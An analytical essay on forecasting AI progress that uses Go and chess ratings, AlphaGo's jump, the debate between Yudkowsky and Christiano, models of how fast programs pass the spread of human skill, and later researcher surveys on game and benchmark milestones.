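Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on the Fan Hui result on 27 January 2016, the day it was announced. He described it as "at least one decade faster than trend" and attributed that observation to DeepMind's researchers. They had written that people previously thought the feat was at least a decade away. That statement was about expectations, such as Rémi Coulom's guess of ten years, and nobody had derived it from a graph. None of the three trends puts AlphaGo Fan ten years ahead, though a decade is defensible if one compares it with Crazy Stone and assumes the slow pace of progress from 2012 to 2016.

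Yudkowsky had already told people privately that he would treat it as a warning sign if a neural network played Go at a level sharply above trend. He thought AlphaGo's result suggested that human intelligence was less complicated than people assumed and that existing algorithms already captured some of its foundations. He also took the result as evidence against the view that progress always follows a smooth exponential curve. One clear exception would refute that view, but it wouldn't show that exceptions are common.

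His other argument doesn't depend on a particular number of years. In a discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, he said that AlphaGo contained very little innovation over earlier AI technology and yet broke the trend in Go (Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021)). Nearly every part had earlier versions, he argued, but those would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. He rejected the assumption that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas must be about 95% as good as the finished one.

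DeepMind's own experiments give this argument some support. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games, combined each with the same search, and had the resulting programs play each other at five seconds a move. Switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, raised the rating by more than 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks into one raised it by about another 600. The residual design came from image recognition. Together, the two changes raised the rating by about as much as the gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Fan.

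These gains come from games between closely related programs, so they would probably be smaller against people. The four networks also learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already played at a very high level. The experiment shows that a small change can make a working system much stronger, but not how much the same change would have helped Crazy Stone.

### Hardware, staff and data

Shortly before the match with Lee, Miles Brundage wrote that people should be somewhat less surprised by AlphaGo's win over Fan. He thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of its published predecessors, but small teams with modest computers had built those programs, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people, a huge cluster and a large collection of human games. Brundage argued that AI has several states of the art at once, each for a different level of effort, and that comparing the largest version of AlphaGo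 with Crazy Stone mixes two of them. Forecasters should expect better results when many experts start work on a neglected problem, and it wasn't obvious to Brundage that AlphaGo had beaten a trend adjusted for that effort.

DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo at two seconds a move give a partial check on the hardware argument:

| Graphics chips | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 | about 280 |
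| 2 | 2,738 | about 840 |
| 8 | 2,890 | about 990 |
| 176 | 3,140 | about 1,240 |
| 280 | 3,168 | about 1,270 |

Brundage correctly emphasized that hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, but more than half of the gain came from adding the second chip. The next 278 chips together added 430 rating points. Running 40 parallel search processes on a single chip probably weakened the one-chip version.

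The two-chip version ran on 48 processors, not vastly more than the 26 cores Zen used to reach 5 dan, but it still had two thirds of the full cluster's lead over Crazy Stone. Without any search, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as tree-search programs that simulated thousands of games for each move. Extra hardware during play therefore explains some of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs, but probably not most of it. If the one-chip version is the fairer comparison, though, hardware explains more than three quarters of the lead.

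Hardware during play explains even less of the later rating gains. Master used a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee but was rated 1,119 points higher. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without search, was rated 3,055, close to AlphaGo Fan with 176 graphics chips.

Brundage's argument is stronger when applied to the effort that went into training. In its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. If games averaged 150 moves, playing them one at a time would have taken more than nine years, so at least a thousand must have been running at once. The finished program needed little computing power to run, but few other groups could have afforded to train it.

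Brundage suspected that AlphaGo might have needed its collection of human games, and said it would be more impressive if DeepMind could train a program entirely through self-play. DeepMind later did this with AlphaGo Zero, which weakened his argument about data. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, and the self-taught version overtook it within 24 hours.

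The rise of the other neural-network programs partly supports Brundage. If Zen's brief 7 dan grade in January 2016 was accurate, Zen was within about a grade of where AlphaGo Fan had been three months earlier, and DeepMind's lead over its rivals was short. But Facebook's program, which used the same kind of method, had gained two or three grades in a few months, also much faster than the old trend. Its progress makes the jump look less peculiar to DeepMind, but no smaller.

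### Progress for each unit of spending

Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was "significantly overestimating" the size of the break made by AlphaZero, a later program that learned Go, chess and shogi by the same method as AlphaGo Zero. He proposed measuring progress in Go by how fast Elo ratings rise with time or with research spending, and guessed that the trends would have continued. To predict AlphaGo Zero, a forecaster would mainly have needed to know how strength depends on spending as a project grows from one programmer to a large team. Christiano admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail, so his guess was closer to a prediction about the data than a finding.

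Yudkowsky replied that even if the curve turned out to be smooth, Christiano would argue that such a surprise couldn't happen with much more powerful AI, because by then everyone would already be spending as much as they could. Christiano agreed that this was his view. He expects things that people have spent little on to be easier to improve, and he expects enormous spending on important AI technologies before they become transformative.

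Yudkowsky and Christiano could both accept that Go ratings rose abruptly over calendar time because DeepMind spent far more than anyone had before. They disagreed about whether that makes Go a useful guide to other areas of AI. Yudkowsky also said that a slightly worse system may fail to produce the exciting result that persuades a company to invest heavily. If he is right, spending can jump too, and adjusting for spending leaves out part of what a forecaster needed to predict.

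Christiano's approach also has a practical weakness, because after the event someone can usually find a measure of effort that puts the new point on a straight line. To test the approach, a forecaster would have to choose the measure and fit the line to earlier programs before the event. For Go, that would require budgets for Crazy Stone, Zen and the other earlier programs. Going from one or two people to 15 or 20 is about three doublings in staff, but without those budgets nobody can say how many rating points that should have added.

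### Was it instant?

In a 2025 online discussion, someone suggested that Go engines had "instantly" gone from poor training partners to far better ones than any human. Another participant objected that Zen was already better than most hobbyists in 2011 and that people had trained against it. This person thought that by 2014 programs were useful even to people preparing to become professionals. AlphaGo also probably couldn't have beaten Lee in October 2015, and it still lost a game to him in March 2016.

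Another participant quoted an older summary in which Go programs took eighteen years to go from worse than children to better than any human, and six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion. The objector accepted both figures but thought the summary left out the years from 2011 to 2015, when programs were about as good as the strongest amateurs.

The length of the crossing depends mostly on where it starts:

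| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Human beginner, before 1987 | best human, 2017 | more than 30 years |
| 6 kyu, end of 1997 | win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 18 years |
| 1 dan, 2009 | win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 7 years |
| Win over Fan Hui, October 2015 | win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 5 months |

Grace chose 2017 as the end of the crossing because of the match against Ke Jie and a calculation about later versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89 of 100 games. If Master would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, Zero should have won more than half of its games against him. The calculation assumes that results between programs predict results against people, but it requires so little of Master that the conclusion is hard to doubt.

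The seven-year row is the most useful for comparison with chess. Going from 1 dan to 9 dan covers about 1,700 Elo points under the older European formula, so Go programs gained roughly 240 points a year. Chess machines had gained about 40 a year on their way to Kasparov's level. Even if AlphaGo was exactly on Zen's trend, Go programs rose from good amateur to top professional strength around six times as fast as chess machines had improved, measured in rating points.

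AlphaGo gained 595 rating points in the five months between its matches against Fan and Lee, a pace of about 1,400 a year. The version that played Lee had larger networks that had trained for longer. Its value network had learned from fast games played by AlphaGo itself, while the earlier one had learned from games played by the policy network alone. The five months are sometimes cited as evidence that the change was gradual, since AlphaGo was for a while better than Fan and worse than Lee. It did pass through the professional range, but it improved much faster than any earlier program had. A program might also have reached Fan's level inside DeepMind some months before October 2015, in which case crossing that range took longer than the public dates suggest.

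### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A fair test of Brundage's argument would run AlphaGo and its predecessors on the same machines. DeepMind did part of this by publishing ratings for AlphaGo on both small and large machines. The test would also require running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's, as Brundage suggested at the time. He thought the best comparison would be with Facebook's darkfmcts3 on equal hardware, but that program had gone offline after the news about AlphaGo. If Crazy Stone had gained 800 points from a large cluster, most of the apparent jump would have come from increased spending on computers.

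Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the questions of whether playing strength also jumped inside DeepMind, how many designs the team tried before AlphaGo, and how good the second-best one was. If the team discarded a long series of programs, each a little stronger than the last, then the public saw a jump because DeepMind showed only the final result. But if ratings rose sharply when the team first combined the two networks with tree search, progress was sudden inside DeepMind too.

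Some of DeepMind's internal record is public. The project began in about 2014, and two of its members, Aja Huang and David Silver, co-wrote a 2015 conference paper on choosing Go moves with a neural network. DeepMind also published ratings for the finished versions and learning curves for AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues describe Zero's progress as smooth, and its games show that it passed quickly through the range of human ability. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones like a beginner, and after 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

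But Zero's curve follows one finished design as it trains, whereas the question on Issawiki concerns the months when people were looking for a design that worked. Dated ratings for DeepMind's prototypes from 2014 and 2015 would answer it. Testing Christiano's version of the trend would also require the cost of each prototype.

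## What the spread of human skill implies about the speed of overtaking

Before a program overtakes the world champion, it has to pass nearly everyone else. A simple model estimates how long it takes to get from one player's level to another's by dividing the rating gap between them by the number of points the program gains each year. The best chess machines gained about 40 points a year on the way to Kasparov's level. Go programs gained about 240 a year between 2009 and 2016, and AlphaGo improved at a rate of about 1,400 a year between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

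### One champion

Under the Elo formula, a player scores 10% against an opponent who is 382 points stronger, because 400 × log₁₀ 9 is about 382. The same player scores 90% against someone 382 points weaker. A program therefore has to gain 763 points (the unrounded total) to go from 10% to 90% against a champion who stays equally strong. If it gains r points a year,

years from 10% to 90% = 763 / r

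A program that gains 50 rating points a year takes 15 years to go from scoring 10% against the champion to scoring 90%, and one that gains 600 takes about 1.3 years. The program draws level halfway through, so the periods before and after that point each last more than seven years at the slower rate and less than eight months at the faster one.

As a program improves, its match results change faster than its scores in single games, because luck partly evens out over several games. Without draws, a player's chance of winning a five-game match is 10% when rated 194 points below the opponent and 90% when rated 194 points above. A program needs to gain 387 points to cover that range, about half the 763 points it needs to go from 10% to 90% in a single game.

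| Change | Points needed | At 40 a year | At 240 a year | At 1,400 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score per game rises from 10% to 90% | 763 | 19 years | 3.2 years | 6.5 months |
| Chance of winning a five-game match rises from 10% to 90% | 387 | 10 years | 1.6 years | 3.3 months |

Someone who follows only the matches will therefore think that the program overtook the champion about twice as fast as the individual games suggest.

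### Everyone below the champion

Suppose that chess players' ratings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 300, and that the champion is rated 2,850. About two thirds of players are then rated between 1,200 and 1,800, and only one in a thousand is above 2,427. A program that gains 50 points a year passes 2,427 about eight and a half years before it reaches the champion's rating.

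These numbers are illustrative, but real ratings are not far from them. ChessStats, a website that ranks players by their FIDE ratings, placed a player with 1,706 points 107,544th of 216,808 in 2026, almost exactly in the middle. It placed a player with 2,009 points 26,129th of 218,279, in the top 12%. A normal curve fitted to those two rankings has a mean of about 1,703 and a standard deviation of about 258.

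| Share of players passed | Illustrative rating | Years before the champion | Rating on the FIDE curve | Years before the champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 27 | 1,703 | 23 |
| 90% | 1,884 | 19 | 2,034 | 16 |
| 99% | 2,198 | 13 | 2,303 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 2,427 | 8.5 | 2,500 | 7 |

The years assume a gain of 50 points a year and a champion rated 2,850. At 600 points a year, the same numbers would be months instead of years.

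Among 217,000 players, the curve predicts about one above 2,850, roughly the level the world's best players have reached. But two ranks near the middle are weak evidence of how many players are at 2,500 or 2,600. If strong players are more common than the curve implies, the 99.9% level is higher and the wait after it is shorter. The curve also fits the lower half less well. ChessStats ranks a player with 1,570 points above 27% of the list, whereas the curve predicts 30%.

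On the illustrative curve, the program gains 50 rating points every year, but a plot of the share of players it has passed would show rapid progress and then apparent stagnation. The program takes 15 years to go from passing 10% of players to passing 90%, and another 19 to reach the champion. It spends the last eight and a half of those years passing the top 0.1% of players.

A forecaster who sees a program pass most club players might expect it to beat the champion soon, even though half the distance remains. Later, when the program passes hardly anyone new for several years, the same forecaster might conclude that it has reached a limit. A rating graph would help avoid both mistakes.

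### Go professionals: close in stones, far apart in points

Go players often describe professionals as close in skill, and measured in handicap stones they are. A contributor to the forum thread *Shin Jinseo* also argued that the top players differed little in strength, unlike in chess, where Kasparov led most of his rivals by about 100 points. If the range of skill from minor professional to champion were very narrow, even a slowly improving program would cross it quickly.

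Professional Go players span a wide range of ratings. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a commenter on Good Judgment Open listed Lee as fifth in the world with 3,515 points and Fan Hui as 633rd with 2,916, a gap of 599. A chess player that far below Kasparov's peak rating would be rated about 2,250, barely master level.

Both descriptions are right because a one-stone advantage decides so many games between strong players. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan grade on the KGS server with a lead of roughly 230 points, which wins 79% of games. At that rate, Fan and Lee were 2.6 grades apart. In Silver and colleagues' tests, the program Crazy Stone gained 597 points from a four-stone handicap, which was worth three free moves under the rules they used, or about 200 points a move. Laskos, in *Go has fallen to computer domination*, guessed that a stone was worth about 300 points at professional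 level.

AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan Hui in October 2015, counting the informal ones, and four of five against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Because it scored 80% against both, its rating gain over those five months equals the gap between the two players. That gap was 599 points, so AlphaGo gained about 120 points a month, or about 1,440 a year.

A program improving at AlphaGo's pace would pass the top-ranked players very quickly. In May 2016, a rating of 3,300 ranked 107th, according to a reply in longshanks' forum thread *Fan Hui*. Going from there to Lee's 3,515 takes less than two months at AlphaGo's 120 points a month, but more than five years at 40 points a year.

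The estimate of 1,440 points a year is rough. Kirby's figures for the same two players, taken from a different version of the ratings, were 480 points apart, which implies 1,150 a year. Go Ratings, which recalculates old ratings as it adds games, now lists Lee at 3,590 for April 2016. The small number of games adds more uncertainty. With ten games against Fan and five against Lee, the standard error on AlphaGo's gain would be about 240 points even if the two men's ratings were exact. But even a gain of 250 points in those months would be a rate of 600 a year, 15 times that of the chess machines.

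People who judged the games without using the ratings also provide some evidence. Laskos reported that Myungwan Kim, a 9 dan professional, said those who had studied the October games generally thought AlphaGo would need a handicap of one or two stones against Lee. At 200 to 300 points a stone, this is a deficit of 200 to 600 points. The ratings gave a deficit of about 375 points, since DeepMind rated the October version at 3,140.

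The range from Fan to Lee was wider in rating points than the range from an International Master to Kasparov, which chess machines took about a decade to cross. The width of the professional range therefore doesn't explain why AlphaGo crossed it in months.

### When nobody knows the program's strength

So far the model assumes that everyone knows how strong the program is. People don't know this before a real match, so they may hold a one-sided match without knowing which side is much stronger.

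Suppose a forecaster's best estimate is that the program and the champion are equally strong, with a standard deviation of 300 points. There is then about a 50% chance that one side is more than 200 points stronger. With a 200-point advantage, the stronger side has a 91% chance of winning a five-game match without draws. A lopsided contest is therefore about as likely as a fairly even one.

The effect on the score is large. The table assumes that the players play all five games.

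| Final score, either way | Sides known to be equal | Gap uncertain by 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 62% | 32% |
| 4–1 | 31% | 34% |
| 5–0 | 6% | 34% |

A forecaster in the second situation should give each side a 50% chance of winning and still expect a score of 4–1 or 5–0 two thirds of the time, so a one-sided result doesn't contradict a 50% forecast. The odds on Metaculus moved during AlphaGo's match against Lee much as we would expect under this kind of uncertainty.

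The uncertainty before that match was about 250 points, a little less than 300, if the three sources of error were independent. AlphaGo could have gained anything from nothing to 600 points since October, which gives a standard deviation of 173 if every value in that range was equally likely. The ten games against Fan left a standard error of about 137, and two versions of the ratings disagreed by about 120 over the gap between Fan and Lee. With a best estimate near zero, the chance of a gap above 200 points between AlphaGo and Lee, in either direction, is a little over 40%.

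For the 1997 chess match, the same calculation gives a much lower probability of a large gap. The six games of 1996 had already established Deep Blue's strength relative to Kasparov's to within about 100 rating points. If the upgrades added another 50 points of uncertainty, the total is about 110. With equality as the best estimate, a gap of more than 200 points then has about a 7% chance.

A fast-improving program also spends little time near the champion's level. A program that gains r points a year stays within 200 points of the champion, above or below, for 400/r years, which is ten years at 40 points a year and about three and a half months at 1,400. If the champion played the best program once a year on a fixed date, about ten matches would be fairly even at the slower rate, while at the faster rate there would be a 29% chance that any match was.

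In practice, a company can test its program privately and delay the match until the program seems strong enough, which makes a gap in the program's favor more likely. If the best estimate is a 200-point lead for the program, again with a standard deviation of 300, the chance of a gap above 200 points in either direction is 59%, and the program is stronger in most of those cases. Some one-sided results therefore come from the choice of date rather than the speed of progress.

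### Separate pools and draws

The model works only if both players are rated on the same scale, and Go players had good reason to doubt that Fan was. He lived in Europe and played few games against leading Asian professionals. In the thread that longshanks started, hyperpape thought a Go rating was unreliable until a player had at least a dozen games against Asian professionals, including some wins or many losses to the weaker ones. Losing repeatedly to very strong players doesn't show whether someone is an average professional or an amateur, because both would lose.

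The list had other odd results. It placed a French amateur above Rin Kaiho, a Japanese professional who had won many titles. Another player, writing in the same thread as Kirby, noted that Andy Liu was 300 points above Fan and also above several famous Asian professionals. Mistakes like these could easily change the gap between Fan and Lee by 100 points or more, but the change would have to be several times larger than that to make AlphaGo's progress as slow as that of the chess machines.

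The Elo formula isn't exact even within one pool. Berg found that people score a little better against much stronger opponents than the formula predicts, so a program may need to gain somewhat more than 763 points to raise its score from 10% to 90%.

Draws are a bigger problem in chess than in Go, where they are so rare that forecasters can mostly ignore them. Regan describes a near-universal belief that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw. Suppose a champion could always draw 20% of games against any opponent and lost the rest. The program's score would then never rise above 90%. If the champion could draw 30%, the score would never rise above 85%. By the definition used here, the program would then never finish overtaking the champion, even if it never lost another game. Chess forecasters can therefore learn more by looking at how often the champion still wins, as well as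 at the score.

### Players who learn from programs

The formula also assumes that the champion's rating stays constant. If the champion gains h points a year, the time becomes 763/(r − h). With a champion who gains ten points a year, the slower program takes 19 years instead of 15, but the program that gains 600 a year takes only about one extra week.

Professional Go players improved once they could use strong programs. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined 749,190 moves that 1,241 professionals played in major games between 2015 and 2019. They used a Go program to calculate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's best move. The average loss was 2.47 percentage points a move before Leela, the first strong public program, appeared in 2017, and it fell by 0.76 points, or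 about 30%, afterwards. The professionals could not use programs during these games, so they must have learned from them beforehand.

Players improved most in the opening, and they made fewer moves that lost ten percentage points or more. Younger players gained more than older ones, and weaker professionals gained more than stronger ones. The last finding suggests that the range of professional skill may have narrowed, so a new program would need to improve less to go from the weakest professional's level to the champion's.

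One weakness of this evidence is that a program judged the moves, so a player who copied its preferences would score better even where those preferences made no difference against people. However, Choi and colleagues also found that better moves led to more wins. The essayist Karlsson cites other researchers' estimate that about 40% of the improvement could have come from moves players memorized from programs, while the other 60% came from moves that differed from the program's choices.

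Karlsson at first exaggerated the result, writing that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players before AI. He corrected this after a reader objected, because the graph showed only the average quality of moves and the uncertainty around that average, not how much players differed in skill.

Fan's case is even less clear. longshanks quoted a newspaper report that Fan's world ranking had risen from 600th to 300th in three months of training against AlphaGo. Uberdude replied that the rise was an error in the ratings, which had since put Fan at 521st, and that most of his recent wins were against Europeans he usually beat.

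Ratings are a poor measure of this kind of learning because they compare players with one another, so if everyone improves equally, no rating has to change. AI Impacts suggests that the record human chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without programs to learn from. Carlsen's record is only 31 points above Kasparov's, which is less than the old chess machines gained in a year. But the true improvement could be larger, because Carlsen's opponents had access to programs too. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) studied the question more directly, by examining 2.8 million decisions by elite players, and argue that recent AI has improved human play.

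In Go, most of this learning came too late to delay AlphaGo's overtaking of human players. The improvement in professional play began about 18 months after the match with Lee, when players got open-source programs they could use to analyze games move by move. In chess, players trained with computers for years before the computers overtook them, so learning may have delayed the overtaking slightly.

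### Programs with gaps in their play

A single rating can also hide a serious weakness. In work first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. It let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo usually did not detect the danger to its ring until it was too late to save it.

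People can use the same attack. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had studied it, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. KataGo's developers trained it on similar positions, but in 2024 researchers found new attacks that beat the retrained versions.

Elo ratings can't describe these results, because they put players in a single order. The attacking program's 97% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 600 points, which would put it far above every professional. But ordinary amateurs can beat it, because it plays badly against anyone who doesn't fall for its trick. The attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would beat the attacking program. In any single order, at least one of those results would look like an enormous upset.

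Programs can also learn things in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, long zigzag sequences in which one side chases the other's stones across the board. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in its training, after it had learned more sophisticated ideas. So while its rating was in the human range, it was unlike any human player with the same rating. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) uses "strange intelligence" for this mixture of superhuman ability and mistakes few people would make.

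This affects the date of overtaking more than the calculations above suggest. A program might beat every professional in ordinary games and still lose to an amateur who had months to look for a flaw. Whether it has overtaken people then depends on how much preparation people are allowed and whether the program may change in the meantime. Lee had no chance to study the version he played in 2016. But finding the attacks on KataGo took a purpose-built program and many games, so they don't show that AlphaGo's victory was a fluke.

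### Who belongs in the human range?

The ratings in the table come from people who enter chess tournaments. Most people don't, and many can't play at all. Including everyone would move the middle of the distribution far down and make the human range much wider, without changing the top.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that the median practitioner of a skill is often much closer to a beginner than to the world's best. Tournament chess fits this only loosely, since the middle of the FIDE list is about 900 points above a beginner at 800 and about 1,150 below a champion at 2,850. The post also suggests that the best chess players are closer to perfect play than to the median player. This is harder to defend, because today's top programs are rated at least 700 points above Carlsen, though on a scale that may not match the human one, and nobody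 knows how much stronger perfect play would be.

The opposite view is that the human range is narrow, because people's brains are so alike. If a small change in design separates a poor thinker from a brilliant one, an AI developer might cross that distance almost at once. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects this argument. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives the reason: breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve. Small harmful mutations could produce large differences between people, and we couldn't infer from this how hard it is to build an AI that crosses those differences.

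AI Impacts also notes that checkers programs took around forty years to go from respectable amateur to world class, much like chess programs. A program playing the quiz show Jeopardy! went from the level of the weaker champions to beyond the best one in only two or three years. But even the weaker champions are far better than most people, and AI Impacts guesses that the full range of human skill would have taken at least a decade. These cases are few and mostly board games, and they measure how long particular groups of programmers needed.

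AlphaGo Zero improved from beginner to champion level in 36 hours of training, which had taken earlier Go programmers decades, but its designers had spent years finding a method that worked. The time it takes AI to get from beginner to champion therefore depends on the method and on whether we count the years spent inventing it.

A third way to define the range is by how good people could become if everyone trained seriously. This leaves out differences in practice, which account for much of the gap between a tournament player and someone who has never learned the rules. Nobody has measured this range in Go, but suppose it spans ten stones. A program that gained one stone a year, like Zen around 2011, would take ten years to cross it. AlphaGo gained about three stones in the five months between its two matches, and at that pace it would take less than a year and a half.

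## Forecasts for other games and for recent AI benchmarks

Extrapolations predicted the dates of milestones in chess and Go better than judgments did, but two games are a small sample. Since 2016, researchers have also recorded forecasts for poker, video games and mathematics, often with probabilities, and many of those forecasts can now be checked.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Respondents estimated when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. At least 24 people answered each question, and each gave three pairs of a year and a probability.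 Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast.

| Task | Date with a 50% chance | What happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | not achieved by 2023 | −4 or worse |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals, July 2019 | about +½ |
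| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar beat a professional in 2018, under easier conditions | unclear |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 did so on the standard set, March 2020 | +5 |
| Match a human novice at a random new computer game within 10 minutes | 2028 | date still ahead | none yet |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have played | 2034 | date still ahead | none yet |

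*Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine Asterisk, reports the Angry Birds result. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, a follow-up survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), reports the poker and Atari results.

The size of these errors depends on how the answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 data by taking the median of the parameters of each person's fitted curve, which gives less weight to extreme answers. This moved the poker date to mid-2021 and the Atari date to late 2033. Depending on the method, the same people's Atari forecast was therefore 5 years too late or more than 13 years too late. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgment.

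Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a survey in 2023. They asked some people for the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by certain years, and others for the years in which that chance would reach certain levels. The chance reached 50% in 34 years according to the first group and in 17 years according to the second. Many of the errors in the chess and Go forecasts are smaller than this 17-year difference.

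Researchers forecast the Atari milestone poorly even when it was only months away. Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new group of researchers in the autumn of 2019, five or six months before DeepMind published Agent57, and the respondents put the milestone at 2024. Their error was about eight times the true wait, proportionally larger than any in the chess and Go table. Like people forecasting Go in late 2015, they probably didn't know that a laboratory was about to succeed, because it had not yet published its results.

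Overall, the 2016 forecasts were not especially pessimistic. They implied that about four of the milestones in the follow-up survey would be reached by the start of 2022, and two were. Asterisk concluded in 2023 that the researchers' forecasts were "just right" overall. But according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Both can be true, because a total or average can look accurate even when the forecasts for some tasks were far too early and those for others were far too late.

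The 2034 date for Go is a forecast about how efficiently programs learn. Respondents read that Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo about a hundred million against itself. These researchers had just seen AlphaGo beat Lee, and they expected the gap in games played to take another 18 years to close. AlphaGo Zero needed only about 2.5 million games to pass the version that beat Lee, which is still 50 times as many as Lee had played.

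### Later revisions

It isn't clear from the follow-up surveys whether researchers' forecasts moved earlier or later after 2016. In 2019, researchers gave earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that in 2022 and 2023 researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of 18. The two comparisons combined the answers differently, and the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve a task publicly, which is normally later than when it becomes feasible.

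The changes between 2022 and 2023 are easier to interpret because the two surveys asked almost the same questions. ChatGPT was released between them, and the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The forecasts for games hardly changed. Among respondents who were given probabilities and asked to name the years, the date for poker moved about one year earlier, the date for Go a year and a half earlier and the date for StarCraft half a year later. All of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Researchers seem to have thought that progress in language models was little evidence of progress in games.

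The 2023 survey still asked about poker and Atari, and respondents gave future dates for both, even though Pluribus and Agent57 had come out several years earlier. Perhaps they hadn't heard of these programs, or perhaps they read the questions more strictly. Pluribus, for example, beat professionals over many hands but never entered the World Series of Poker.

### StarCraft and what counts as a fair match

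StarCraft is a war game in which players gather resources and command dozens of units in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. Korzekwa (2020), writing for AI Impacts, estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner level to superhuman play, from 1998 to 2018. This is about half the time chess took, but both dates are uncertain. The start date is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so he was not the best human player.

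Chess players alternate turns, so moving the pieces faster gives a computer no advantage. In StarCraft, a player who gives commands faster or more precisely can win with a worse plan. Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it is limited to the speed at which a human can give commands. The version that beat MaNa could also view all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas people have to move a camera around. In January 2019, a version that had to control a camera lost a live game to him. Because there are no agreed rules on speed and vision, people can reasonably disagree by a year or more about when programs overtook the best players.

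In early 2017 Brundage gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018, and someone bet with him on it. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa in December 2018, but the company didn't announce the result until January. The win came a few days before the deadline, although nobody outside the company could have known this at the time. In a 2017 contest between StarCraft programs, the best one using deep learning (many-layered neural networks) had come only fourth. That contest used the older version of the game, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that programs improved quickly just before reaching professional level, as they had in Go.

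### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Brundage also published a list of forecasts for 2017, with probabilities, and scored them a year later. He reported a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. His calculation included one forecast he had marked as not applicable. Without it, the score for the other 11 is 0.21.

Three of those 11 forecasts came from extending a graph of Atari scores, on which random play is 0% and a professional game tester is 100%. Brundage gave an 80% chance that the best program's median score across the games would be between 300% and 500% at the end of the year, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%. The result was 434%. The third forecast, about the mean score, was also right. The Brier score for these three is 0.12, against 0.25 for the other eight. Giving every forecast a 50% chance would also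 score 0.25, so nearly all of his advantage over guessing came from the graph.

In all four forecasts he got wrong, he overestimated progress. They covered speech recognition, StarCraft, using what a program learned on one task to help with another, and the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. He blamed two of these errors on trusting a few optimistic experts. He also noted that he couldn't have underestimated progress on some questions, because a forecast that a program will pass a certain score is still right if the program far exceeds it.

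The Atari forecasts succeeded only because researchers used more computing power. The program that scored 434% used far more than earlier ones. The best score that Brundage knew of with resources similar to those of 2016 was 223%, well below his range. He had made a similar argument about AlphaGo. Forecasting by extending a trend in results therefore also assumes that researchers will use enough computing power to continue it.

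### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In their 2021 discussion of whether AI progress is abrupt, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their forecasts differed. They chose whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is an annual contest for secondary-school students, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

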